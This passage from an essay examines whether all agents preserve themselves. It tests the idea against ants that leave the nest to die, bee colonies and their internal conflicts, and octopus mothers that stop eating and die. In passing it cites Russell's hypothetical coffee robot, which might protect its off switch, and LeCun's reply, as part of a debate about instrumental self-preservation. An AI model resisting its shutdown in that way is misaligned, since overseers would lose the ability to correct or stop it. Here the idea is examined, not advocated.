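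| Ants treated | Died within 75 days after spores | Died within 75 days after spore-free liquid | Where the fatally infected ants died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers | 158 of 196 | 33 of 266 | Outside the nest |
| Queens | 6 of 8 | 1 of 11 | Inside the nest |

Giehr and Heinze concluded that all 158 workers had left the nest before they died. This is partly an inference, because they checked the nests at most once a day and saw 38 infected workers dying outside, and healthy workers occasionally carried corpses. The researchers never saw a live queen outside the nest.

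Some of the workers were laying eggs, as a few young workers do when a colony loses its queen. These eggs are unfertilised and develop into males. Giehr and Heinze expected the egg-laying workers to stay in the nest, as queens do, but they left too. The fungus had destroyed most of the ovaries, but the researchers could still examine those of 14 infected workers, and nine had an egg developing. Leaving therefore depends on caste, not on whether an ant is breeding. Hamilton's rule can explain this, but only after the fact. A dying worker has few eggs left to lay, and her corpse would contaminate the nest where she laid the others.

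Biologists have suggested that an animal about to die should put its remaining energy into reproduction, since it has no reason to save it. They call this terminal investment. Giehr and Heinze found no sign of it in their queens. In seven of the eight colonies with an infected queen, no new eggs appeared between the treatment and her death. But queens treated with the spore-free liquid nearly stopped laying too, so the handling or the day and a half of isolation that followed may have been enough to stop them. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about how infection itself affects a queen's laying.

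Queens of another ant, *Cardiocondyla obscurior*, do lay more when infected. *Ant queens increase their reproductive efforts after pathogen infection* (Giehr, Grasse and colleagues, 2017) reports that median weekly egg counts rose from 8 to 11 in heavily infected queens, from 8 to 12 in lightly infected queens, and from 6 to 6.5 in uninfected queens. The study had only 19 infected queens and six controls. Most of the lightly infected queens survived until the experiment ended 24 days later, so the extra laying was not confined to queens near death.

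The difference between the two species may come from how long their queens live. A *Cardiocondyla obscurior* queen lives for about 26 weeks, and her colony can easily replace her. Many *Temnothorax* queens live for ten years or more, so they have more to gain from fighting an infection. Two of the eight that received spores were still alive at the end of the experiment. A queen that stays in the nest may therefore be protecting herself while she has a chance of recovering.

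Giehr and Heinze also considered that a dying queen may simply be unable to leave, since a *Temnothorax* queen in an established colony stays in the nest even if researchers remove all her workers. They noted that even a colony with only one queen should benefit if she left once she was certain to die. The opposite responses of queens and workers fit their reproductive roles, but the experiment can't show that a queen stays because she might still reproduce.

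### What makes the workers leave

Some parasites change their host's behaviour in ways that help the parasite spread, so the fungus might be controlling the ants. *Ophiocordyceps*, a group of fungi that specialise in ants, cause infected workers to leave the nest and die on plants, where the spores can spread. Sola Gracia (2018) examined 1,240 hours of video of carpenter ants infected with one of these fungi. Nestmates kept feeding the infected ants and did not remove them from the colony, although the infected ants spent more time near the entrance.

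Heinze and Walter used the carbon dioxide treatment partly to test this possibility, since a fungus can't steer ants that don't have it. *Ants die alone, protecting their nest mates from infection* (2010) reports that uninfected workers exposed to 95 per cent carbon dioxide also left the nest to die. *Increased Risk Proneness or Social Withdrawal?*, a study of another ant species, cautions that the gas may do more than shorten life, for instance by damaging nerves. But Heinze and Walter also watched more than 1,600 workers in 28 untreated colonies, and National Geographic reports that 92 per cent of those that died had left the nest first.

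*Metarhizium* is also unlikely to be manipulating the ants. It infects many kinds of insect, and Pull and colleagues argue that such a fungus is less likely than a specialist to evolve ways of controlling ants. But they think specialist fungi may benefit from getting their hosts out of the nest, because ants in the nest could destroy the infection. Manipulation therefore can't be ruled out just because leaving protects the colony.

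Leaving may also just be what sick insects do. Many animals, including some with no colony to protect, become sluggish and withdraw from others when ill or injured. *Zombies without puppeteers* (Starks, 2026) describes a pilot experiment on paper wasps, whose workers desert their nests when they carry a certain parasitic insect. Researchers implanted a sterile piece of nylon in one worker from each of 13 nests and handled another worker from the same nest without implanting anything. Six of the implanted wasps deserted, compared with one of the others. A living parasite is evidently not needed to make a wasp leave, and the same may be true of ants.

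Giehr and colleagues note that carbon dioxide has opposite effects on queens and workers in social insects. Queens start laying eggs, while workers' ovaries stay inactive, and the workers begin foraging early and die away from the nest. Weakness alone doesn't explain this difference, because we would expect it to make queens leave too. Sickness may well trigger a worker's departure, and the behavior may have evolved because it protects her relatives. Heinze and Walter suggested that the ants follow a general rule of leaving whenever they are dying, in case the cause is contagious. Ants dying of old age would then leave too, but the colony would lose very little.

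There is little evidence that nestmates force the workers out. Chapuisat reports that the dying ants in the 2010 experiment left without being carried. In the 2018 experiment, infected workers mixed freely with healthy ones, and one was carrying an egg. If the colony had attacked the infected workers until they left, we would expect some of them to have damaged legs or antennae. None did, although three of the six infected queens that died had such injuries. Honeybees may behave similarly. *Ecto- and endoparasite induce similar chemical and brain neurogenomic responses* reports that nestmates do not attack parasitised bees, which suggests that those bees leave the hive without being forced out.

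### Pupae that signal to be killed

A pupa, the stage between larva and adult, can't leave the nest when it is infected. In the invasive garden ant *Lasius neglectus*, workers kill pupae infected with a fungus. Pull and colleagues found that workers pull an infected pupa out of its cocoon, bite holes in it and spray it with poison, mostly formic acid, which enters through the holes and stops the fungus. Most of these pupae are still alive when the workers remove them from their cocoons. After five days of this treatment, 95 per cent fewer pupae produced spores. When the researchers gave small groups of ants a pupa already covered in spores, 42 per cent of the ants caught fatal infections, compared with none of the ants given a pupa that workers had treated.

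Workers find the infected pupae by scent. When Pull and colleagues washed the waxy hydrocarbons off infected pupae, workers unpacked 72 per cent fewer of them. But the scent might be only a by-product of illness. Mosquitoes, for example, find people partly by the carbon dioxide in their breath, but breathing out did not evolve to attract mosquitoes. Biologists call such a by-product a cue, and use "signal" only for something that evolved because of its effect on the receiver.

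Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues (2025), in *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies*, tested whether the scent is a by-product of illness or a signal to workers. They gave worker pupae either spores or a spore-free liquid, waited three days, and then kept each pupa alone or with two adult workers for up to 42 hours. A by-product should appear in every infected pupa, while a signal that takes resources to make should appear only when workers are there to respond. The table shows the results for two hydrocarbons that earlier work had linked to the immune response.

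| Worker pupae | Expected if a by-product | Expected if a signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133 infected, with workers | Increase | Increase | Increase |
| 69 infected, alone | Increase | No increase | No increase |
| 57 uninfected, with workers | No increase | No increase | No increase |
| 64 uninfected, alone | No increase | No increase | No increase |

Ants rub their own hydrocarbons onto everything they groom, so the extra scent might have come from the workers. To rule this out, Dawson and colleagues fed the workers for three weeks on sugar made with carbon-13, a rare, heavier form of carbon. Carbon-13 naturally occurs in about 4.4 per cent of the molecular fragments they measured. Suppose the share is 24.4 per cent in the workers' hydrocarbons and 9.4 per cent in those on a pupa. These are 20 and 5 points above the natural level, so a quarter of the hydrocarbon on the pupa came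 from the workers. Subtracting that quarter leaves what the pupa made itself.

The scent was not a side effect of the immune response either. Three immune genes became more active in infected pupae whether or not workers were present, but only the pupae with workers produced more of the two hydrocarbons. The amount of fungus in a pupa also did not predict how much of the hydrocarbons it produced. Manipulation by the fungus does not explain the scent, because the scent leads workers to destroy the fungus.

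To test whether the scent was enough to trigger an attack, the researchers transferred it to healthy pupae. Workers unpacked more of the worker pupae coated with scent from infected pupae than of those coated with scent from uninfected ones, though the difference was barely statistically significant. In the same test on queen pupae, they unpacked 5 of 35 coated with scent from infected pupae and 1 of 38 coated with scent from uninfected ones. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of the four groups. That comparison has a weakness too, because workers may handle infected pupae more than healthy ones, and the handling itself might change the scent.

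Infected queen pupae produced no extra scent, even though they had received about ten times as many spores as the much smaller worker pupae. They were bringing the infection under control, so they had no reason to signal to be killed. The amount of fungus in worker pupae kept rising, while in queen pupae it peaked and then fell to almost a third, which suggests that the queen pupae weren't saving themselves at the colony's expense. The immune genes of healthy queen pupae were also 35 per cent more active than those of healthy worker pupae.

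The queen pupae did not have a fatal infection, so the comparison does not show that queens and workers respond differently to one. Dawson and colleagues expect that a queen pupa would also signal if the fungus overwhelmed her, but they have not tested this. If they are right, the signal would depend on whether a pupa can recover, and caste would matter only because queens fight infection better.

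## Whether the worker or the colony is the agent

A defender of the universal reading can answer the insect cases by denying that a worker is an agent. Cells at the surface of human skin die to form a barrier and then flake off, but this doesn't mean that people lack a drive to survive. On this view, the colony is the agent and a worker is only a part of it, so the colony preserves itself by losing workers as a body loses skin cells. Omohundro's list of systems with the basic drives already included insect hives.

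More than a century ago, the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler compared an ant colony to an animal's body, with the castes as its tissues. He gave biologists the word "superorganism" for a colony so integrated that they can treat it as one organism. In a passage quoted in *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms*, Wheeler could find no purpose in a colony except "maintaining itself in the face of a constantly changing environment" until it could produce other colonies. Twyman and Gardner (2026) compare queens to the cells that become eggs and sperm, and workers to the rest of the body. In both cases, each part needs the other. *Honeybee aging as an emergent property of a self-organizing dissipative system* treats even the ageing and death of individual bees as a way the colony regulates itself.

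### How a honeybee colony picks a home and warms its brood

The honeybee colony is a good test of this reply because it does several things that look like the acts of a single animal. One is finding a home after it swarms in late spring or early summer. The old queen leaves the nest to one of her daughters and hangs from a branch with about half the workers, up to 10,000 bees, while a few hundred scouts search for a hollow tree or a similar cavity. Seeley, Visscher and Passino (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*, explain how the swarm chooses:

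1. A scout that finds a cavity inspects it, flies back and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the swarm. The angle of the dance gives the direction of the site and the length of each run gives the distance. She repeats the dance 100 times or more for an excellent site, but only about a dozen times for a mediocre one.
2. Other scouts follow the dance and visit the site. They dance for it only if they also judge it good enough.
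3. Each time a scout comes back from another visit, she dances about 15 circuits fewer. A bee that starts at 90 performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 circuits in all, while one that starts at 30 performs 30 + 15 = 45. A threefold difference on the first return becomes a sevenfold difference in total.
4. Once about 15 scouts are at one site at the same time, they go back and make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. The swarm usually takes off an hour or more later.

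A swarm can take off before all its dancers agree. Seeley and colleagues tested this on Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, which has so few trees that swarms had to use the nest boxes provided. When there were two equally good boxes, swarms took off while scouts were still dancing for both. The researchers then put five identical boxes side by side, so that the scouts spread out and took longer to reach 15 at any one box. Four swarms took an average of 442 minutes to leave, compared with 196 minutes when there was a single box.

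Swarms also choose well. When the researchers offered four 15-litre boxes and one 40-litre box, which has enough room for a colony's brood and food, swarms chose the large box in four trials out of five, although scouts never found it first. Competition between dancing scouts produces the comparison without any scout having to compare all five boxes, so it makes sense to credit the choice to the swarm.

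A colony also keeps its brood at a nearly constant temperature. Honeybee pupae can't keep themselves warm, and they often develop deformed wings, legs or abdomens if they spend too long below 32 °C. In *Coping with the cold and fighting the heat*, Stabentheiner, Kovac and colleagues (2021) used a heat-sensitive camera to measure the temperature of a hive's central comb while they varied the temperature around it. Across average outside temperatures from 13.9 to 40.6 °C, the comb that held the pupae averaged between 34.8 and 35.9 °C. Some workers produced heat with their flight muscles when it was cold, and workers spread water droplets over the comb to cool it by evaporation when it was hot.

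These feats of coordination don't show that the worker is only a part of a larger agent. Seeley and colleagues describe each scout as "an autonomous agent", and Stabentheiner and colleagues note that a bee has more freedom in how she responds to heat or cold than a cell in a body does. A scout can also inspect a knothole and decide that it is too small, which a skin cell can't do. The colony and the worker could both be agents, just as an army and its soldiers can have different aims. If they are, a worker that dies for the nest would refute the universal reading, which is about every agent, even if her colony survived.

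### Workers that lay eggs and workers that remove them

All the bees in a swarm need a home, so they have little to disagree about when house-hunting. They have more reason for conflict over who produces the colony's males. Honeybee workers can't mate but, like some worker ants, they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A male bee has only one set of chromosomes and passes all of it to each of his daughters, so full sisters have a relatedness of 0.75. But a honeybee queen mates with ten or more males, so most of her workers are half-sisters and their average relatedness is only about 0.3. A worker is half as related to a sister's son as she is to that sister.

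| Who laid the male egg | Worker's relatedness to it if the queen mated once | If the queen mated with ten males |
|---|---|---|
| The worker herself | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The queen | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Another worker | 0.375 | 0.15 |

A honeybee worker would spread her genes most by laying eggs herself and stopping other workers from laying. *Worker policing in the honeybee* (Ratnieks and Visscher, 1989) showed experimentally that workers discriminate strongly against male eggs laid by other workers, a behavior biologists call worker policing.

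Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, studied four ordinary colonies to measure how often workers lay eggs and other workers remove them. In each colony, the queen and most of her workers had different forms of an enzyme. A fresh egg contains its mother's form, so the enzyme usually shows whether the queen or a worker laid it. Workers had laid 2.75 per cent of the male eggs in samples up to two hours old, but only 0.29 per cent in samples up to 16 hours old, because other workers had removed most of the worker-laid eggs. When Visscher put worker-laid eggs into two of the hives, half of them disappeared in under half an hour. From that rate of removal, Visscher estimated that workers lay about 7 per cent of male eggs, although anything from 4 to 14 per cent would fit the data. Only about one adult male in 1,000 is a worker's son.

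One drawback of policing is that workers sometimes remove the queen's eggs by mistake. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* reports that they removed 9.6 per cent of her male eggs over two days, though she replaced most of these within three days.

In *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, Ratnieks and Wenseleers argue that workers give up reproduction largely because policing, in which nestmates destroy workers' eggs, makes laying pointless. They calculated from Hamilton's rule that about 54 per cent of honeybee workers should lay eggs without policing. In colonies that have lost their queen, where policing stops, about 40 per cent do, compared with 0.01 to 0.1 per cent when a queen is present. The comparison is imperfect because a colony without a queen is also dying and will soon have no more sisters for the workers to raise. But Ratnieks and Wenseleers also report that, across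 ten species, fewer workers lay where nestmates destroy a larger share of the eggs.

Larvae and workers have a similar conflict over which larvae become queens. By the same kind of calculation, about half of female honeybee larvae should become queens if they could choose, but only about 0.01 per cent do, because workers control what each larva eats. In the stingless bee genus *Melipona*, queens and workers grow up in identical sealed cells, so workers can't control a larva's caste through its food. Up to 20 per cent of the females become queens, although a colony needs only one or two a year, and the workers kill the surplus.

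Honeybee conflict is most violent when a colony reproduces. *Contextual organismality* describes how young queens fight to the death until one is left, after which the colony settles into close cooperation. *Swarming Generates Rebel Workers in Honeybees* reports that larvae exposed to signs of a coming change of queen grow into workers that put more into their own reproduction. These workers would otherwise raise their sister's offspring, to which they are less closely related than to their mother's.

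### How much conflict one organism can contain

Bodies contain conflict too, so conflict within a colony doesn't by itself show that the colony is not an organism. Cancer cells multiply at the expense of the body they belong to, and *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, by Rainey (2026), describes cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that spread from animal to animal and evolve as lineages of their own. In a rough equivalent among honeybees, a clone of workers from one South African subspecies has been invading the colonies of another since 1990 and laying eggs there, which the hosts raise into more egg-laying invaders. The review *Cancer* calls such behaviour "social cancer".

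The American biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann therefore used the amount of conflict as the test. In *Beyond society* (2009), they proposed that an organism is a unit whose parts cooperate almost unanimously and have very little conflict. The parts don't have to touch one another, be genetically alike, develop from a single cell or even belong to the same species. In a talk, *What is an organism?*, they specified that the test measures actual conflict. This matters for honeybees, which have much to fight over but whose policing leaves the queen as mother of 999 males in every 1,000. By this test, a honeybee colony is an organism, or very nearly one.

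*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* gives more weight to whether the parts' inclusive fitness interests coincide. The cells of a body are nearly all genetic copies of one another, so their interests coincide almost completely. Honeybee workers' interests overlap much less because their average relatedness is 0.3. Strassmann and Queller (2007), in *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms*, describe colonies as having both a common purpose and a good deal of cross-purpose.

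In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha asked when biologists are entitled to treat something that evolved as an agent with goals. His main condition is unity of purpose, meaning that its evolved traits work together towards one overall goal. Most animals meet this condition because their eyes, legs and stomachs all contribute to survival and reproduction. A honeybee swarm looking for a home clearly meets it too. The same colony meets it less fully when some workers lay eggs and others eat them, though this policing keeps the effect small.

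Neither test involves how long the colony lasts, so a biologist can use them to decide whether a colony is an agent before asking whether it preserves itself.

### Colonies that die every year

Honeybee colonies seem to preserve themselves. When the outside temperature drops below 15 °C, the bees gather into a tight cluster. *How stressors disrupt honey bee biological traits and overwintering mechanisms* reports that bees in the middle shiver to produce heat while those on the surface press together as insulation, which keeps the core at about 21 °C on average. With enough stored honey, a colony can survive winter after winter.

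But a colony that cared only about its own survival would not swarm. The old queen and half the workers leave a finished nest for a branch in the open, and the colony they leave behind has a new queen who still has to mate. Swarming makes sense as a way of producing more colonies, which Wheeler put after self-maintenance in his account of the colony's purpose.

Bumblebee colonies last less than a year. A queen that mated the previous autumn comes out of hibernation in spring, founds a nest and raises workers. In late summer or autumn the colony produces new queens and males. *Big city Bombus* notes that the old queen, the workers and the males all die before winter, so only the newly mated queens survive to found new nests. Many wasp colonies follow the same cycle.

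Honeybee colonies live through cold winters by storing food and huddling together. Bumblebee colonies in the same countries could in principle have evolved to use their late-summer food to survive too, but they use it to raise queens that will leave, and winter kills the old colony. Natural selection favoured colonies that turned their food and labour into offspring, even though nothing of the old colony remained afterwards.

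These colonies also tend to be less united than a honeybee colony. *Social Context and Reproductive Potential Affect Worker Reproductive Decisions* reports that queens and workers of the buff-tailed bumblebee, *Bombus terrestris*, attack one another and eat one another's eggs towards the end of the season. Workers in that species produce about 5 per cent of males while the queen is alive, and *Worker-Born Males Are Smaller but Have Similar Reproduction Ability to Queen-Born Males* gives a figure of over 20 per cent for another species, *Bombus hypnorum*. *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* reports that about 85 per cent of the males tested in that species, which lives in the American tropics, were workers' sons.

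Yellowjacket workers sometimes kill their queen. Kevin Loope filmed 18 laboratory colonies and saw this happen in three, and Live Science reports that 13 of 31 mature colonies collected from the wild showed signs of it. Loope (2015), in *Queen killing is linked to high worker-worker relatedness in a social wasp*, found that the killings were linked to closer relatedness among the workers. Killing the queen could benefit workers where she mated only once, because a worker is then more closely related to her own sons and her sisters' sons than to the queen's. Once the colony is producing males, she passes on more of her genes if workers lay the male eggs. It would be odd to describe the killing as the colony preserving itself.

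### Choosing the agent before looking at what survived

The reply works for honeybees if we first identify the colony as the agent because it has little internal conflict, and if we also accept that a worker is not an agent herself. A worker's death from stinging is then like an animal's loss of a skin cell, and is not a counterexample to the claim that all agents share the same drives.

Applying the same standard to other species creates a problem for the defender, because treating the colony as the agent removes some counterexamples but adds others. If bumblebee colonies are united enough to count as agents, they are agents that die every year without trying to survive the winter. If colonies with that much conflict are not agents, their members are. Ratnieks and Visscher list stingless bees alongside bumblebees as a group in which workers of some species often produce males. If this is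 true of *Trigona*, the stingless bees that let forceps pull them apart rather than release their grip, then the workers that died in that experiment count directly against the universal reading.

The defender could avoid all of them only by changing the unit from case to case:

| If the agent is | When a honeybee worker loses her sting | When a bumblebee colony reaches winter |
|---|---|---|
| The individual insect | The worker dies | Only the new queens survive |
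| The colony | The colony survives | The colony dies |
| The gene | Copies survive in her relatives | Copies survive in the new queens |

Someone who names the colony as the agent in the first case and the young queens in the second is only naming whatever survived. Some part or group nearly always survives, so such a claim can't be proved wrong and predicts nothing. Queller makes a related point about organisms in a passage quoted in *David Queller on individuality*. We can't choose any level we like above the individual animal and expect to find all cooperation and no conflict there, so finding it tells us something.

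Focusing on genes may avoid the choice between worker and colony, because copies of a gene survive the death of either. The English biologist Richard Dawkins popularised this gene's-eye view in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He called genes replicators, because they pass on copies of themselves, and bodies their vehicles, which carry the genes for a while and then die. In this view, a worker's death and a colony's yearly collapse are the same kind of event, because in each a vehicle breaks up after helping to pass on the genes that built it. The view explains egg-laying and policing equally well, since a gene in one worker may be able to spread in a way that the same gene in another worker can't.

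The selfish-gene view is very successful as biology, but it gives little support to the thesis about agents. "Selfish" is a metaphor, and a gene doesn't notice a threat and change its plans. A worker's DNA is destroyed when she dies, and only the sequence lasts, because other bodies also carry it. We also know without studying any animal that the genes around today are those whose copies survived. Most importantly, Omohundro and Bostrom argued that survival is useful to agents that want something else, such as to play chess, but a gene has no other goal that its survival could serve.

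Some definitions of agency similarly guarantee self-preservation. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), required an agent to act on its surroundings in ways that help keep it going. Philosophers who start from self-maintenance have also taken an interest in colonies. *Revising the Superorganism* points out that Wheeler meant "superorganism" to cover the colony's physiology, whereas biologists now mostly use it for a unit that natural selection acts on.

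A definition like this is useful for distinguishing a bacterium, which feeds and repairs itself, from a thermostat. But it makes the statement that all agents preserve themselves true by definition, whatever animals do. A honeybee would stop being an agent when she stung. Russell's coffee robot, which neither feeds nor repairs itself, might never have been an agent, and in that case the statement would give us no reason to expect it to protect its off switch. To test whether agents tend to preserve themselves, we need a definition that allows for agents that don't, such as the broad one under which an agent is anything that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others.

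## Octopus mothers that stop eating and die

Octopuses mostly live alone and come together only to mate, so nobody can treat an octopus's death as the loss of a small part of a larger agent, such as a colony. They are also good at solving problems, and the common octopus, *Octopus vulgaris*, has almost half a billion neurons (Wang 2018, *Molecular Neuroendocrinology of Maternal Behaviors and Death in the California Two-Spot Octopus*). Yet in most octopus species the female broods a single clutch of eggs, stops eating, and dies around the time they hatch. Biologists call this semelparity, which means reproducing in a single episode and then dying.

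### From laying to death

A female octopus attaches her eggs to a rock or the wall of her den. She guards them and keeps them clean and supplied with oxygen by stroking them with her suckers and blowing water over them.

In *Multiple optic gland signaling pathways implicated in octopus maternal behaviors and death*, Wang and Ragsdale (2018) observed 16 brooding females of the California two-spot octopus, *Octopus bimaculoides*, and compared them with unmated females. Every octopus had four live fiddler crabs available each day.

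| Stage | What the female does | Crabs eaten per day | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmated | Leaves her den and pounces on prey | 1.31 | – |
| Brooding and feeding | Stays with her eggs and grabs crabs that pass the den | 1.17 | 8 days |
| Brooding and fasting | Tends her eggs and ignores the crabs | 0 | 11 days |
| Decline | Leaves her eggs and deteriorates | 0 | Until death |

The mothers came from the wild and may already have been brooding for some time, so the feeding stage probably lasts longer than eight days. Once a female had gone four days without eating, she never ate again.

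In the last stage, some females sat limply on the bottom of the tank. Others kept slamming into the corners, causing deep wounds that did not heal. They groomed themselves excessively, and a few ate the tips of their own arms. Hunger alone does not explain this behavior, because common octopus females can survive more than 38 days without food and stay alert and active even after losing a lot of weight.

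The decline also does not depend on having eggs to guard. *Octopus senescence* (Anderson, Wood and Byrne, 2002) describes similar symptoms in males after mating. *Exploring the Effect of Age on the Reproductive and Stress Physiology* (Chancellor, Grasse and colleagues, 2023) reports that males decline at around the same age whether or not they have mated, and that two-spot octopuses with no opportunity to mate still decline within 12 to 14 months.

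### A brood that lasted 53 months

In most shallow-water species, brooding lasts one to three months. *Deep-Sea Octopus (Graneledone boreopacifica) Conducts the Longest-Known Egg-Brooding Period* (Robison, Seibel and Drazen, 2014) reports that one mother brooded her eggs for 53 months, the longest brood on record for any animal. Using a remotely operated vehicle, the researchers first saw her in April 2007 as she crawled towards a rock 1,397 metres down in Monterey Canyon, off California. When they returned 38 days later, she was on the rock with a clutch of eggs, and they recognised her by her scars.

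They visited the site 18 times over the next four and a half years. She was there on every visit until September 2011, covering the same eggs, which grew from 1.5 to 3.3 centimetres long. In October she was gone, and about 160 torn, empty egg capsules remained on the rock.

The researchers never saw her eat. She pushed away crabs and shrimps that came too close, and ignored pieces of crab offered with the vehicle's mechanical arm. But their visits covered only a small fraction of the 53 months, and they thought she might have eaten crabs that threatened the eggs, or some of the eggs. The observations are therefore much stronger evidence of how long she brooded than of how long she fasted. She would have needed very little food, because the water was about 3 °C and she hardly moved. Over the years she shrank, her skin slackened and her eyes turned cloudy. The researchers did not see her die,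 but inferred it from what happens to other brooding octopuses.

### What happens without the optic glands

In 1977 Jerome Wodinsky showed that a mother can recover after she has stopped eating. Wodinsky removed the optic glands, a pair of small organs between the brain and the eyes, from Caribbean two-spot octopuses (*Octopus hummelincki*) that were brooding and fasting. Wang recounts that after recovering from surgery, these females abandoned their eggs, started eating live prey again and put on weight. They lived 5.75 months longer than females that kept their glands, and some mated again and laid a second clutch. Wodinsky concluded that the glands were a "self-destruct" system.

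The extra months are a long time for an animal whose shallow-water relatives mostly live less than two years. However, the result comes from one species, and as of 2017 nobody had studied the effect in any other cephalopod (the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish), according to *Cephalopods as Predators* (Villanueva, Perricone and Fiorito, 2017).

The glands that cause a mother's death also make octopuses fertile. In a young octopus, nerves from the brain suppress the glands. At maturity this suppression ends, and the glands swell and release hormones that make the ovaries or testes grow. When experimenters cut the nerves early, a female's ovary can grow from 0.2% to 20% of her body weight within a month.

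Wang and Ragsdale looked for the hormones involved by measuring which genes were active in the glands at each of the four stages. After mating, genes for several small molecules that control feeding in other animals became much less active, while genes for enzymes that process cholesterol, the raw material of steroid hormones, became more active. When fasting began, another gene became more active. Its counterpart in fruit flies weakens insulin signals and can make tissues waste away however much the fly eats. The feeding molecules did not appear in the octopuses' arms at any stage, so their loss was specific to the glands rather than part of a general breakdown. But that loss can't be enough to stop a mother eating, because mothers kept eating for days after it.

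In a later study, Wang, Pergande and colleagues (2022), in *Steroid hormones of the octopus self-destruct system*, measured the chemicals themselves and found that three steroid pathways became more active after reproduction:

- One produces pregnenolone and progesterone, which vertebrates also make.
- Another produces 7-dehydrocholesterol, which cells can turn into cholesterol. It is toxic in large amounts, and The Independent notes that children with a genetic disorder of the same chemistry may injure themselves repeatedly, rather as dying octopuses do.
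- The last produces components of bile acids, which in vertebrates help to digest fat.

Ragsdale suggested that separate pathways might explain the variety of changes in a dying octopus. Both studies compared glands from different stages, so they show which chemicals change along with the behaviour but not which one makes the octopus stop eating.

Chancellor and colleagues swabbed the skin of living two-spot octopuses and found that females in decline had about three times as much of the stress hormone cortisol as females that had not yet laid eggs. The declining females also had less progesterone, although the 2022 study found the progesterone pathway more active in the glands after mating. Progesterone levels may differ between the skin and the glands, or they may rise early and fall later. The study sampled only four octopuses in their reproductive stage and eight in decline.

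### Mothers that keep eating, and mothers that breed again

Brooding doesn't always end an octopus's appetite. Villanueva and colleagues report that brooding common octopuses cut their food intake by about 90 per cent. In the laboratory, brooding females of *Bathypolypus arcticus*, a deep-living octopus, occasionally took food from a keeper's hand.

A North Pacific bigeye octopus, *Octopus californicus*, ate normally for the five months she tended her eggs. Khen, McCormick and colleagues (2022) describe her in *First known observations of brooding, development, and hatching of fertilized eggs*. She laid 200 eggs in a tank in San Diego in May 2021. One night in October she crawled out of the tank and died, though her keepers had noticed no signs of decline. They suspected hormones had made her leave, partly because the only other escape attempt they had seen in this species was also by a brooding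 female, but they couldn't be sure. The keepers increased the flow of air through the water to make up for her absence, and the eggs began to hatch ten weeks after her death.

The clearest exception is the lesser Pacific striped octopus, *Octopus chierchiae*. Pappas reports in Live Science that females mate several times, brood several clutches and do not self-destruct as their eggs get ready to hatch. Wang hopes to find out what the optic glands do differently in this species.

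### Why the decline evolved

Wang and Ragsdale reject the simplest explanation, that making eggs exhausts the mother, because Wodinsky's females laid a second clutch after losing their glands. A mother is therefore still physically able to recover when her fast begins.

To explain the decline, we have to ask what an early death could gain her. A mother is equally related to all her offspring, so relatedness cancels out, as it did for the sterile worker. Suppose that *N* young from an average clutch survive to breed, that a mother who avoided the decline would have a probability *p* of living to raise one more clutch, and that whatever causes the decline adds *S* surviving young to the present clutch. Selection favours the decline when

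*S* > *p* × *N*

In a made-up example where *N* is 2 and predators are so common that *p* is only 0.05, the second clutch is worth 0.1 young on average. Selection then favours anything that improves the first clutch by more than 5 per cent, even if it kills the mother. If *p* is 0.5, the improvement has to be more than 50 per cent.

Biologists have proposed several sources of *S*. One is that a dead mother can't eat her young. Octopuses are cannibals, and hatchlings from the same clutch often eat one another. But a mother could also spare her young by moving away. The explanation fits females better than males, because males decline too and it would apply to them only if they posed a similar danger to their own young.

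Wang and Ragsdale also suggest that without such deaths, big old adults would crowd out the young. Octopuses keep growing as adults and can double their weight in a month. But a mother's death makes room for all young octopuses, not just hers. A female that survived would benefit from the room left by mothers that died and could still have a second clutch, so her genes should spread. The explanation could work if young octopuses grew up near their mothers, but young two-spot octopuses disperse after hatching.

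The need to guard the eggs explains part of the fast, because a mother that goes hunting leaves them exposed. Wang and Ragsdale's females stopped hunting before they stopped eating. But guarding the eggs doesn't explain why a mother would refuse a crab at the entrance to her den, unless a crude mechanism turns off her appetite altogether.

The decline may also be a side effect of how an octopus turns its body into eggs. O'Dor and Wells (1978), in *Reproduction Versus Somatic Growth*, activated the optic glands of immature common octopuses and tracked radioactively labelled leucine, one of the building blocks of protein. The glands' secretions stopped the muscles from making protein and left more free building blocks in the muscles, which could then go towards the eggs. If *p* is low in the wild, there would be little selection for stopping this process once the eggs are laid.

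The last explanation seems the most promising, because it also covers males and unmated octopuses, whose glands mature too. It would also explain why surgery adds months of life in a tank, where there are no predators. But the crucial number is *p*, and Wodinsky's experiment shows only that *p* can be well above zero in captivity. If this explanation is right, adult striped octopuses should have a better chance than their relatives of surviving between broods, or should lose less of their first clutch when they spare themselves.

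### A drive that ends before the task does

An octopus mother resembles the robot in LeCun's reply to Russell. The robot's "self-preservation instinct disappears" once it has brought the coffee. Similarly, an octopus that will never breed again has nothing left to do that requires her to stay alive after her eggs hatch.

But the mother stops eating weeks before her eggs hatch, while they still need her. This need not be a mistake. If her reserves will last 60 days and the eggs will hatch in 50, eating does nothing more for them, just as a robot with enough charge to reach the kitchen has no reason to recharge on the way. The deep-sea mother's eggs did hatch, whether or not she ate. This explanation is harder to apply to the two-spot mothers that left their eggs during the decline. To find out whether fasting harms the eggs, someone would need to compare how many hatch under mothers that eat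 and mothers that fast.

A second difference is that survival is no longer useful to LeCun's robot because it has finished its only job, whereas an octopus mother will have no more clutches largely because her glands are about to kill her. Some of the females whose glands Wodinsky removed had another clutch. It would therefore be circular to explain a mother's death by saying that she had no future breeding to lose, unless predators would almost certainly have killed her before she could breed again.

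LeCun's robot loses its reason to survive because it has delivered the coffee, but the octopus's decline does not seem to depend on whether she has finished her task, since octopuses that never mate decline on a similar schedule. The robot would also only stop resisting harm, whereas a dying octopus may injure herself. That looks more like a body breaking down than a decision that life is no longer useful.

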